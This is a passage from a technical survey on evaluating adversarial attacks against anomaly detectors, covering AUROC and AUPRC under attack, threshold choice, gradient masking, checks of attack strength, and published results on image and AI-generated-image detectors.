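A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 50%. An attack can push AUROC below that by raising the scores of normal inputs and lowering those of anomalies. If each side moves by 3 instead of 1.5, most anomalies score below most normal inputs and the AUROC is 1.7%. If each moves by 4.5, it rounds to 0.0%. Even lowering only the anomalies' scores, by 4.5, gives an AUROC of 14.4%. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) also interpret 50% as a random ranking and 0% as an inverted one in *RAID*, a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures.

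At an AUROC of 0%, the detector's score still contains information about the inputs, because reversing its sign would rank the attacked inputs perfectly. Reversing the sign wouldn't work as a defence, since the reversed detector would have an AUROC of 1.7% on clean data, and an attacker who knew about the reversal would push the scores the other way.

An attacked AUROC of 50% means that the attacker had just enough budget to stop the detector separating normal from anomalous inputs, not that the detector is guessing. In the table above, the detector at 50.0% still has an AUROC of 98.3% on unattacked inputs, and a slightly larger attack budget would take its attacked AUROC below 50%. Chance level is a useful reference point on a graph of AUROC against the budget, but a poor criterion for deciding whether a detector is robust enough.

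### Precision when anomalies are rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. If a fraction π of inputs are anomalous, then

precision = π(1 − FNR) / (π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR)

where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. Take 10,000 inputs, 1% of them anomalous. Without an attack, the detector raises 91 true alarms and 495 false ones, a precision of 15.6%. The false-negative attack leaves 44 true alarms among the same 495 false ones, or 8.2%. The false-positive attack leaves all 91 true alarms but buries them among 4,380 false ones, or 2.0%.

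By this measure the false-positive attack is the worse of the two, but precision ignores the cost of a miss. Suppose that a missed anomaly costs $1,000 and checking a false alarm costs $5. The 10,000 inputs then cost about $11,200 without an attack, $30,700 after the false-positive attack and $58,200 after the false-negative attack. Ruff and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold either to minimise such costs on validation data or to satisfy a hard constraint of the setting, and the same costs can put the two attacks on one scale. (One minus precision is the false discovery rate, which some methods can provably limit.)

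### What AUPRC adds, and why test sets don't compare

The AUPRC averages the precision obtained with each anomaly's score as the threshold. The next table gives the same detector's precision at the original threshold and its AUPRC on two test sets that differ only in their share of anomalies.

| Measure (%) | No attack | Anomalies attacked | Normal inputs attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
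| Precision at 1.645, 1% anomalies | 15.6 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| AUPRC, 1% anomalies | 68 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| AUPRC, 50% anomalies | 98 | 85 | 85 | 50 |

AUPRC, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for both one-sided attacks. Only precision at the frozen threshold differs between them.

The AUPRC rows also show why values from test sets with different shares of anomalies are not comparable. The attacked detector has an AUPRC of 85% with 50% anomalies, higher than the unattacked detector's 68% with 1% anomalies. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists the shares in common test sets. Anomalies make up 0.19% of the time points in the UCR time series archive, 12.14% of the readings in the water-treatment dataset SWaT, 72.93% of the test photographs in MVTec AD, and 90% of the images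 in the usual CIFAR-10 test, where one of the ten classes is normal. Random scores have an AUPRC equal to the share of anomalies, so an AUPRC of 90% on that CIFAR-10 test is chance level.

Even a complete inversion barely shows on such a test set. If every normal input outranks every anomaly, the AUPRC of a large test set is

1 − ((1 − π)/π) · ln(1/(1 − π))

The lowest possible AUPRC is 0.5% when π, the share of anomalies in the test set, is 1%. It rises to 31% when π is 50% and 74% when π is 90%. On CIFAR-10 with π at 90%, an attack that reduced AUROC to 0% would therefore leave an AUPRC of 74%, which looks respectable to anyone who doesn't know π.

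If an evaluator reports both error rates, readers can calculate precision for whatever share of anomalies they expect in their own data. Evaluators can also recompute AUPRC for a different share by weighting the test inputs. In a test set with equal numbers of normal inputs and anomalies, for instance, counting each normal input 99 times gives the AUPRC for 1% anomalies. Each false alarm then counts 99 times too, so the estimate is noisy unless the test set contains many normal inputs.

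### The argument over which area to use

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or AUPRC better suits anomaly detection. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) prefers AUPRC, on the grounds that AUROC is optimistic because it weights both classes equally. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, recommend AUROC alone because AUPRC rises with the share of anomalies. That objection is strong for comparisons between papers or datasets, but weaker for comparisons of the same test set before and after an attack, because the share stays constant.

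McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to prefer AUPRC. They prove that both areas are averages over the scores t of the anomalies:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · average of FPR(t)/P(t)

FPR(t) is the share of normal inputs that score above t, and P(t) is the share of all inputs that do. Apart from the constant 1 − π, the two areas differ only in that AUPRC divides FPR(t) by P(t). Few inputs score above a high t, so this division gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues also show that swapping a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC more when the pair ranks higher.

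In the Gaussian example with 1% anomalies, suppose an attack lowers one anomaly's score from 3 to 1.5 and leaves the other anomalies unchanged. The share of normal inputs scoring above it rises from 0.1% to 6.7%, so its term in the AUROC average falls by under 7 percentage points. Precision at its score falls from 79% to 12%, so its term in the AUPRC average falls by 67 points.

The difference is even larger for an attacker who fills the analysts' queue with harmless inputs. If the attacker changes only 99 of the 9,900 normal inputs so that they score above everything else, the AUROC falls from 98.3% to 97.3% and the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold rises from 5.0% to about 6.0%, but the AUPRC falls from 68% to 21%. AUPRC is therefore more informative than AUROC when people work through a ranked queue, whether or not anomalies are rare. When every alarm gets the same treatment,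 the two error rates measure the damage directly, and neither AUROC nor AUPRC adds much.

### Measures at a chosen operating point

Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, object that AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. They report that makers of anti-virus software tolerate a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000 or less. In the Gaussian example, a rate of one in 10,000 requires a threshold of 3.719. At that threshold, the false-negative attack cuts the share of anomalies caught from 23.6% to 1.3%, and the false-positive attack raises false alarms per 10,000 normal inputs from 1 to 132. Neither change can be read from the AUROC, which is 85.6% after either attack.

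For such users, Škvára and colleagues consider the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate and the area under the leftmost part of the ROC curve, up to a chosen false-positive rate. If an evaluator keeps the threshold set on clean data, the detection rate under attack measures how the attack affects a running detector. Recomputing the threshold for each attacked set instead measures how well the scores still rank anomalies above normal points.

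The false-positive rate at 95% detection is a common measure in work on out-of-distribution detection. The evaluator usually recomputes the threshold after an attack so that 95% of the anomalies exceed it, then reports the share of normal inputs above it. In the example, the rate without an attack is 8.8%, at a threshold of 1.355. After the false-negative attack, the threshold must drop to −0.145 to catch 95% of the anomalies, and the rate rises to 55.8%. After the false-positive attack, the threshold stays at 1.355, and the rate is also 55.8%. When the attacker changes both anomalies and normal inputs, the rate is 95%. Like AUROC, this measure therefore doesn't distinguish the false-negative attack from the false-positive attack, and it reports misses as false alarms.

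Freezing the threshold at 1.355 fixes this. The false-negative attack then leaves the false-positive rate at 8.8% and cuts detection from 95% to 55.8%. But finding that threshold required labelled anomalies, which the operator of an unsupervised detector may not have.

### F1 and thresholds taken from the test labels

The F1 score combines precision and recall, the share of anomalies that the detector catches:

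F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. With 1% anomalies and the frozen threshold, the example detector's F1 is 26.6% without an attack, 13.8% after the false-negative attack and 4.0% after the false-positive attack.

Many papers use the test labels to choose a threshold that makes their results look better. *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* sets the threshold so that the number of alarms equals the true number of anomalies in the test set. In the Gaussian example, this raises the clean F1 from 26.6% to 63%, although the anomaly scores are the same. Both one-sided attacks then give the same F1, 18%, because the threshold moves to compensate for whichever side the attacker changed. *Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators* (2026) goes further and picks the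 threshold with the highest F1 on the test predictions. It describes this as each model's best operating point, but bases its conclusions on AUPRC and AUROC.

A threshold chosen using the labels can serve as an upper limit on what tuning could achieve on clean data. Choosing it this way on attacked data assumes that the operator already knows which attacked inputs are anomalous, and so would not need a detector. Some thresholds are set so that the number of alarms equals the number of anomalies. These are easy to recognise in reported results because precision, recall and F1 are all equal, since there are as many false positives as false negatives.

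Fourure and colleagues measured how far the choice of protocol alone can move F1. They trained one-class support vector machines with default settings on network connections from the KDD dataset and changed the evaluation in three stages:

| Evaluation | F1 | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of data for testing, threshold from training data | 10.2 | 29.9 | 73.6 |
| Anomalies from the training split moved to the test set, threshold from test labels | 76.2 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
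| Only 5% of data for testing, so fewer normal inputs | 94.0 | 87.2 | 73.5 |
| Threshold with the best F1 on the test set | 97.1 | 87.3 | 73.7 |

All figures are percentages, averaged over 100 runs. F1 rises from 10.2% to 97.1%, while AUROC stays within 0.2 points. Most of the rise in F1 occurs because a larger share of anomalies in the test set raises precision at a fixed threshold without changing recall. If a defence paper used the last protocol for its own results under attack and copied a rival's figures from a paper that used the first, it would report a large improvement even with no defence.

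### Success rates and their denominators

An "attack success rate" means little until the author says what the attack's successes are a share of. The false-negative attack in the example has at least four success rates:

- 55.8% of all anomalies pass after the attack. This counts the 8.8% that would have passed anyway.
- 47.0% of all anomalies pass because of the attack.
- 51.5% of the anomalies that the detector used to catch now pass.
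- 13.0% is the relative fall in AUROC, from 98.3% to 85.6%.

Eddoubi and colleagues use the last definition. They avoid accuracy and F1 under attack because nobody had calibrated the detectors' thresholds for their data. That reason is sound, but readers could easily mistake the result for a share of inputs, which it is not. The clearest denominator for a false-negative attack is the number of anomalies that the detector caught before the attack. For a false-positive attack, it is the number of normal inputs that raised no alarm before the attack, which gives 41.3% in the example.

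When normal and anomalous inputs are pooled, misses affect the result less as anomalies become rarer. Xaviar and Ardakanian report the share of decisions that are still correct after the attack, counting suppressed anomalies and false alarms together. In the Gaussian example with 1% anomalies, that share, calculated over all inputs, falls only from 95.0% to 94.5% under the false-negative attack, although the attack hides more than half of the anomalies. It falls to 56.1% under the false-positive attack.

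### How far each score moved

Error rates count only whether a score crossed the threshold. The shift of each score, s(x + δ) − s(x), also shows how close the other inputs came to crossing it. If an attack lowers an anomaly's score from 5 to 1.7, the detector still catches it at a threshold of 1.645, but a slightly larger budget would probably hide it.

Averages of these shifts can mislead. Suppose one attack lowers every anomaly's score by 1.5, while another lowers the scores of one anomaly in ten by 15 and leaves the rest unchanged. Both have an average shift of 1.5, and their AUROCs are close, at 85.6% and 88.5%, but their miss rates are 55.8% and 17.9%. Plots of the score distributions before and after the attack, like those Azizmalayeri and colleagues give for two defended detectors, show such differences. A table can give much of the same information by listing the median, 10th percentile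 and 90th percentile of the shifts.

Shifts also depend on the scale of the score. Taking the logarithm of a positive score and its threshold changes every shift but leaves AUROC, AUPRC and the error rates the same. To compare detectors, one can divide each shift by the distance from the clean score to the threshold. A ratio of 1 means the attack moved the score exactly to the threshold.

### Seeds, restarts and the number of anomalies

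Retraining a detector from a different random seed changes its scores, so a result from one run may be luck. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* reports an average AUROC under attack of 25.8% on MVTec AD over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. With only three runs, the usual 95% interval for the average, which assumes roughly Gaussian variation, extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side, from about 18% to 33.5%. Five runs, the number Li and colleagues used, would halve the interval's width if the spread stayed the same. *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* repeated its experiments on two small medical datasets 500 times because the results varied so much.

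When a white-box attack is run from several random starts, the evaluator should count only the most damaging start for each input, because an average would understate what the attacker can achieve. An average is appropriate for a transfer attack, because the attacker cannot check which start worked on the real detector. Eddoubi and colleagues average over three starts when choosing the settings for their transfer attack.

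More seeds cannot make up for a small test set. If 55.8% of attacked anomalies evade detection, the 95% confidence interval is about ±14 percentage points with 50 anomalies in the test set and about ±3 with 1,000. AUROC is also unstable when one class has few members. Hermary and colleagues assigned random predictions to test sets with different shares of anomalies, 100 times for each share, and found that a single run could reach an AUROC of about 75% by chance.

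The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty. The evaluator draws inputs at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculates every measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure form its interval. The evaluator should draw each input's clean and attacked scores together, because the change caused by the attack is usually known more precisely than the clean or attacked figure alone. Images of the same product, or readings from the same hour, should also stay together, since they are not independent.

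### The minimum to report

A reader can judge the damage, and recalculate it for a different setting, from the following numbers:

- **Threshold:** its value, the rule and data that produced it, and confirmation that it and any scaling constants stayed fixed under attack.
- **Clean error rates:** the false-positive and false-negative rates on the test set.
- **Attacked error rates:** the false-negative rate with anomalies attacked and the false-positive rate with normal inputs attacked, both at the frozen threshold.
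- **AUROC:** four values, for no attack, anomalies attacked, normal inputs attacked, and both attacked.
- **AUPRC:** the same four values, with the share of anomalies in the test set beside them.
- **Precision:** at the frozen threshold, before and after each one-sided attack, for the share of anomalies expected in use.
- **Success rate:** the number of decisions that each attack changed from right to wrong, over the number that were right before it.
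- **Score shifts:** the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, separately for anomalies and normal inputs.
- **Uncertainty:** the numbers of normal inputs, anomalies, training seeds and attack restarts, with an interval for each main result and a note of what varied between runs.

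## Checking that the attack was strong enough

If PGD hides 30% of a detector's anomalies, then perturbations within the budget can hide at least 30% of them, but a better attack might hide 80%. An error rate measured under attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, and an AUROC measured under attack is an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC.

A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one proves little, because it may have missed a harmful perturbation that exists. Experience with image classifiers suggests that this happens often. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven seemed robust only because their gradients were useless to the attacker, and better attacks defeated six of those completely and the other one partly. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in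 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen more, although the designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and concluded that the problem was how researchers ran their tests.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't lead an attacker to harmful perturbations that exist. Suppose the two-sensor detector rounds each reading to one decimal place before computing its score. A tiny change in a reading almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD started at the anomaly (2, 0) never moves, whatever the budget. But an L∞ budget just above 0.35 lets the attacker reach readings that round to (1.6, 0.4), which score 0.849, below the detection threshold of 0.9. Without rounding, the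 attacker needed a budget of 0.364, so rounding makes the detector slightly easier to fool even though PGD fails.

For steps like this, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack computes the score with the real rounding, but computes the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. More generally, if the score is s(x) = h(g(x)) and g changes its input only a little, the attack uses

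∇s(x) ≈ ∇h(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

At (2, 0) this gives (0.707, −0.707), the gradient of the original detector, and four steps of 0.1 take the anomaly to (1.6, 0.4). If g changes its input a lot, the evaluator can replace it with a smooth function that approximates it. This function should replace g only when computing the gradient, because Athalye and colleagues found that using it to compute the output as well made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

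*Keep It Real* (2025) tested image compression as a way to remove perturbations before classification. One compression model did well against attacks that used gradients computed through it, but its accuracy collapsed when the attack used BPDA or no gradients. Against another, attacks that used the true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as expected when nothing masks the gradients.

Random choices inside a detector mask gradients too. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Cao and colleagues used to attack their own detector, averages the gradient over n draws of those choices, r₁ to rₙ:

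∇E[s(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇s(x, rᵢ)

Suppose one entry of the gradient varies between draws, roughly as a Gaussian with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. A single draw has the wrong sign 46% of the time, so a signed step on that feature is nearly random. Averaging 20 draws cuts this to 33%, and 100 draws to 16%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends first fixing the randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't the reason.

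Computer arithmetic can also mask gradients by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that classify marks on ballots. Some networks' outputs reached exactly 0 or 1, so the computed gradients were zero. A modified loss fixed this without changing the networks. Gradients can also vanish or explode over long chains of computation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists incorrect gradients through diffusion models as a known problem and finds that no single procedure yet handles masking in every setting.

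### What should happen as the budget grows

Evaluators can look for masking and other faults by checking whether the attack behaves as a strong attack must. Carlini and colleagues compiled most of the usual checks and warn that a useless defence could pass them all. A failed check is more informative, because it nearly always means the attack or its code needs work.

An attack should never help the detector, since the attacker can always leave the input alone. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) report results where it did in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps from 10 random starts against their detector, COBRA. Under attack, its AUROC rose from 92.8% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 60.7% to 84.9% on the carpet images of MVTec AD. Either the table contains errors or the attack moved many scores the wrong way. For a deterministic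 detector, an evaluator can prevent the latter by also scoring the clean input and keeping it when the attack finds nothing better. Capping the carpet figure at its clean value would lower COBRA's average AUROC under attack on MVTec AD from 75.1% to 73.5%.

Damage should also not shrink as ε grows. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images directly, and one detector had an AUROC of 5% at a budget of 16/255 but 7% at 32/255. The 7% can't be the worst case, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The error hardly matters here because the detector's ranking is almost completely inverted at both budgets, but a similar error at an AUROC of 70% could change a conclusion. A likely cause is that the evaluators reused the step size and number of steps they had chosen for transfer attacks.

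A large enough budget must defeat any detector. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Normal and anomalous images then get the same score, so no detector can have a worst-case AUROC above 50% under the joint attack. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any defective image with any normal one, so the miss rate must reach 100% if even one normal image passes. A curve that levels off before these limits points to a broken attack, as in the TCCM test, where PGD did not reach a ceiling of two-thirds. If the attacker can change only some features, the evaluator has to work out whether those features have a limit and what it is.

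### More steps and more starts

Doubling the number of attack steps should barely change the result. If the AUROC under attack is 76% after 20 steps, 70% after 40 and 66% after 80, the attack is still improving, so none of these figures is the detector's worst case. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on ordinary photographs with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one published case needed a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

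Transfer attacks are an exception, because extra steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute model. Eddoubi and colleagues stopped at 10 steps for this reason, and found that running 30 steps instead changed the damage by at most 4.6 percentage points.

Adding random starts should also stop raising the miss rate. Carlini and colleagues report that 10 starts have worked well in earlier research. If each start has a 30% chance of finding a successful perturbation for a given anomaly, 10 starts will find one 97% of the time. But if the chance is 2%, they will find one 18% of the time, and the miss rate may look stable after 10 starts while it is still rising slowly. Plotting the miss rate against the number of starts, up to perhaps 100 on a small sample of anomalies, would show whether it is still rising.

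### Weaker attacks as a yardstick

PGD should do at least as much damage as the one-step FGSM. If FGSM does more, PGD is probably stuck at a poor solution, or its steps are too short. Mirzaei and colleagues tested COBRA on the VisA product photographs and measured an AUROC of 74.0% under FGSM and 74.9% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks on classifiers. AutoAttack should have been much stronger than FGSM. One of its usual objectives compares the scores of several classes, which an anomaly detector doesn't have, so *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* describes replacing it with PGD. This is a reason not to assume that a well-known classifier attack will be strong against a detector.

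A white-box attack should beat a transfer attack and any attack that uses only score queries. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, the detector that had an AUROC of 7% under direct attack had 1% when the perturbations came from a different detector. Both detectors used features from the same type of pretrained network, which probably helped the transfer. Athalye and colleagues used the same comparison to spot masking in a classifier defence. Its accuracy was 80% under the designers' white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack, and a BPDA attack reduced it to 30%.

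The attack should also beat random noise of the same size. In *RAID*, Eddoubi and colleagues ran this control on supervised detectors, trained on labelled real and generated images, but it works the same way for unsupervised anomaly detectors. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε, clipped to the range from −ε to ε, and compared it with a transfer attack on 1,000 images. Across budgets from 8/255 to 32/255, noise lowered AUROC by 9.8–15.9% of its clean value, while the attack lowered it by 64.8–86.8%. Most of the attack's damage therefore came from the direction of the changes rather than their size.

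The noise in that control was somewhat weaker than the budget allowed. Only about a third of its values were at the limit after clipping, so its L2 norm was about 72% of the maximum. Moving every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down at random, would be a stricter control, though it probably wouldn't close such a large gap.

Random noise can also serve as a crude attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input and checking whether any succeed where PGD failed. With the squared score, PGD without a random start never moves from the normal input (1, 1) of the two-sensor detector. But about 1 in 24 random changes within an L∞ budget of 0.8 raises an alarm, so an evaluator would notice the broken attack almost immediately. For images, random search is so unlikely to succeed that passing this check is only weak evidence that the attack was strong enough.

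As with random starts, the evaluator should keep the most damaging result for each input across all the attacks. If one attack hides anomalies 1 to 40 out of 100 and another hides 31 to 70, the detector misses 40% under each attack, but an attacker who tries both hides 70%. A results table with one column per attack doesn't show the combined rate.

### The checks applied to a defended detector

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* compares three attacks on the defended version of its four-image detector. The defence makes randomly shifted copies of the image, cleans up each copy's features with a small network, and takes the median of the resulting anomaly maps. The adaptive attack combines EOT over 10 shifts with BPDA for the shifting operation, and differentiates directly through the clean-up network. The table gives results in percent at an L∞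 budget of 8/255. PRO (per-region overlap) measures how well the anomaly map covers each defective region.

| Dataset and measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, image AUROC | 97.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| MVTec AD, PRO | 91.9 | 72.5 | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| VisA, image AUROC | 89.5 | 73.3 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| VisA, PRO | 91.3 | 81.7 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| MPDD, image AUROC | 76.3 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
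| MPDD, PRO | 84.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 52.1 |

As expected, PGD lowers the detector's performance on MVTec AD images slightly more than FGSM, and the adaptive attack lowers it by another 9.1 points. An evaluation that stopped at PGD would have overstated the detector's robustness by at least that much.

On VisA, the adaptive attack lowers image AUROC by 0.7 points less than plain PGD does, so it missed perturbations that plain PGD had found. This gap could be chance, since the PGD result has a standard deviation of 1.0 across training seeds. But the adaptive attack is also 7 points weaker on PRO, where the standard deviation is 1.2, and chance is unlikely to fully explain that. BPDA's approximate gradients may have needed more steps, and 10 shifts may have been too few for a stable average. Starting the adaptive attack from plain PGD's images, running it for longer and keeping whichever result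 is worse for the detector on each image would remove the discrepancy.

FGSM also beats PGD on PRO for MPDD, a set of photographs of metal parts. The 1.9-point gap is small compared with the standard deviation of 6.4, so it may well be due to chance. But the table doesn't fully support the paper's claim that FGSM is the weakest attack in all settings, which the paper uses as evidence against gradient masking.

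The paper also reports the defended detector's AUROC at several budgets. It fell smoothly from 97.9% with no attack to 67.0% at 16/255 on MVTec AD, and from 88.5% to 54.3% on VisA. The curves pass the check that damage grows with ε. But 16/255 is only about an eighth of the budget needed to turn every image grey, so they don't show whether the attack succeeds at that budget, where it must.

A more basic problem is that the attacks follow gradients of DistanceProbe, the network that predicts the detector's patch distances. Tramèr and colleagues warn against objectives that can be maximised without the attack succeeding. The probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the true distances on held-out patches, which is good, but maximising the attack's objective on the probe could still fail to fool the detector, especially since the predictions may be less accurate on attacked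 images. If so, adding steps won't fix the problem, because they only optimise the attack further against the probe.

An attack that queries the real score would help to settle whether gradient masking is present. The paper argues that AutoAttack would add nothing because it would need the same probe, but one part of AutoAttack, Square Attack, uses no gradients and could query the detector itself. Without such a test, the results show only that the detector keeps an AUROC of 67.1% on MVTec AD against one adaptive attack, which is not enough to support the paper's claim to have ruled out gradient masking.

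### When a paper reports that PGD failed

*Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* reports that PGD "generally failed" to find adversarial examples for its detector, GOAD, on medical and network tables. It attributes this to GOAD's large number of transformations and relatively small networks. That may be right, and an L∞ attacker does have fewer values to perturb in a table with few features. But the paper doesn't state the budget, norm, number of steps or number of restarts, so a reader can't tell whether the attacks were strong enough for their failure to be evidence of robustness.

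GOAD's score contains a possible cause of masking. The detector measures the distance d from a transformed input's features to the centre for each of the M transformations, and gives the correct transformation m the probability

P = (exp(−dₘ²) + c) / (Σ exp(−dₖ²) + Mc)

The small constant c prevents the detector from being confident about inputs far from the training data. For an anomaly far from every centre, the exponentials are negligible compared with c, so P stays at about 1/M as the input moves. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−d²) rounds to exactly zero once d² exceeds about 104, and the gradient is then zero too. PGD would fail at the first step, even if a small perturbation could hide the anomaly. The published results don't show how many anomalies were that far away.

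An evaluator could find out with four tests:

1. **Count the zero gradients.** If many anomalies start with a gradient of zero, PGD can instead minimise the sum of the squared distances dₘ² to the correct centres, which doesn't flatten out. The real score still decides whether the attack worked.
2. **Walk towards normal data.** Move each anomaly in a straight line towards a normal record that passes, and note where the alarm stops. If it stops within the budget and PGD failed on that anomaly, PGD was at fault.
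3. **Raise the budget.** PGD should start to succeed at the latest when the budget covers the whole distance to such a record.
4. **Search exhaustively where possible.** The thyroid data have only six features. Trying 11 values of each within the budget takes about 1.8 million scores per anomaly, which is practical for a model as small as the linear one GOAD used there.

If any of these finds anomalies that evade the detector within the budget, PGD failed because it was too weak an attack, not because the detector was robust. If PGD succeeds at large budgets and neither the walk nor the grid finds anything at small ones, the detector is probably robust at those small budgets, at least on the thyroid data. The network data have too many features for a grid, so the evaluator would have to rely on attacks that use only score queries, and the conclusion would be less certain.

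## What published attacks have measured on images, sensor data and networks

Researchers have attacked undefended anomaly detectors for product photographs, AI-generated images, sensor readings and networks of online accounts. Most of the attacks did serious damage with small budgets. The main exceptions were the tests of TCCM and GOAD, which may have used attacks that were too weak. But the researchers attacked different inputs and measured budgets in different units, and several reported only a metric that doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

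### Product photographs

Before testing their own defence, AdvRAD, Cao and colleagues ran PGD with an L∞ budget of 2/255 against five existing detectors on the toothbrush photographs in MVTec AD. The attack raised the scores of good toothbrushes and lowered those of defective ones.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Clean AUROC (%) | Attacked AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-GAN | Reconstruction error | 96.7 | 0 |
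| SPADE | Distance to stored normal examples | 88.9 | 0 |
| CFlow | Likelihood under a normalizing flow | 85.3 | 0 |
| FastFlow | Likelihood under a normalizing flow | 94.7 | 0 |
| CFA | Distance in adapted pretrained features | 100 | 0 |

An AUROC of 0 means that every good toothbrush had a higher anomaly score than every defective one after the attack. Attacking images of both good and defective toothbrushes makes this reversal much easier, because each score has to move only about half as far as it would if only one group were attacked.

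AUROC usually gives no information about errors at a particular threshold, but an AUROC of exactly 0 means that at every threshold the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate or both are 100%. For example, if the defective toothbrushes score at most 4 after the attack and the good ones at least 6, any threshold below 6 raises an alarm on every good toothbrush, and any threshold of 4 or more misses every defective one. At a given threshold, each error rate is the same whether the attacks on good and defective images run together or separately, so at least one of the two attacks alone would make the detector misclassify every image it targets. The published AUROC doesn't show which one.

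The toothbrush test set has only 12 good toothbrushes and 30 defective ones, which makes 360 good-defective pairs. Each good toothbrush is in 30 of them, so a single unusual photograph can change the AUROC by 8.3 points. The clean difference of 3.6 points between SPADE and CFlow is therefore weak evidence that SPADE is better.

A fall from 85% or more to 0 is far too large to be chance, but 12 photographs are too few to rule out exceptions. If one good toothbrush in ten resisted the attack, there would be a 28% chance that a sample of 12 included none of them. Toothbrushes might also be unusually easy to attack, although SPADE's average over all the products in MVTec AD also fell to 0% at the same budget. Because all five detectors reached the minimum, the results don't show which is the most robust, though a test at 1/255 might have.

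### AI-generated images

Some detectors of AI-generated images need no training. They use the autoencoder with which many image generators decode a compressed code into pixels. That autoencoder can usually compress and rebuild the generator's own images with little error, but real photographs with more. The detector therefore flags images with a low reconstruction error, and its anomaly score is the negative of that error. A false-negative attack has to raise a fake's reconstruction error so that it passes as a photograph.

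Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three detectors of this kind:

- **AEROBLADE** uses the reconstruction error itself, measured with LPIPS, a distance between images that a neural network computes from their features.
- **HFI** subtracts the error for a slightly blurred copy of the image, which reduces the influence of simple backgrounds.
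- **RDD** also compares the image with a rotated copy.

The test used 300 images from three generators and 100 real photographs. It attacked only the generated images, with L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 10/255 and 20 PGD steps from a random start. One version of the attack maximised the LPIPS reconstruction error, and the other maximised the distance between the codes for the attacked and clean images. Lo and colleagues' similar attack left anomalies unchanged because it had to minimise that distance, but here the attacker wants to increase it.

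AUROC generally fell to 50% or less at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. If attacked fakes had the same distribution of scores as real photographs, a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would miss 95% of the fakes. Demchenko and colleagues don't report such rates, saying that training-free detectors come without a threshold and that their scores vary between datasets. The budget at which each detector reaches 50% is somewhat uncertain. If each generator supplied 100 of the fakes, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 50% extends about 8 points either way.

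The attack on reconstruction error was stronger than the attack on codes. Under the attack on codes, HFI's AUROC with one of the autoencoders levelled off at about 40% once the perturbation size passed 4/255, then rose slightly, which means the attack was no longer finding the best perturbations.

Demchenko and colleagues conclude that RDD is the most robust of the three detectors and AEROBLADE the least. But they tested every detector on the same attacked images, and the stronger attack maximises almost exactly the quantity that AEROBLADE measures, which leaves out the terms that HFI and RDD subtract. Attacking each detector's own score might reduce or remove the difference in robustness.

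The full version of RDD has a second score, which measures how well the generator's diffusion model can remove noise from the image's code. On 100 images from Midjourney, this score became better at recognising fakes as the perturbation grew, because the attack pushed the images away from what the diffusion model had learned. The combined detector therefore lost less accuracy, particularly under the attack on codes. However, neither attack targeted the second score, so this result doesn't show that the combined detector would withstand an attack that did.

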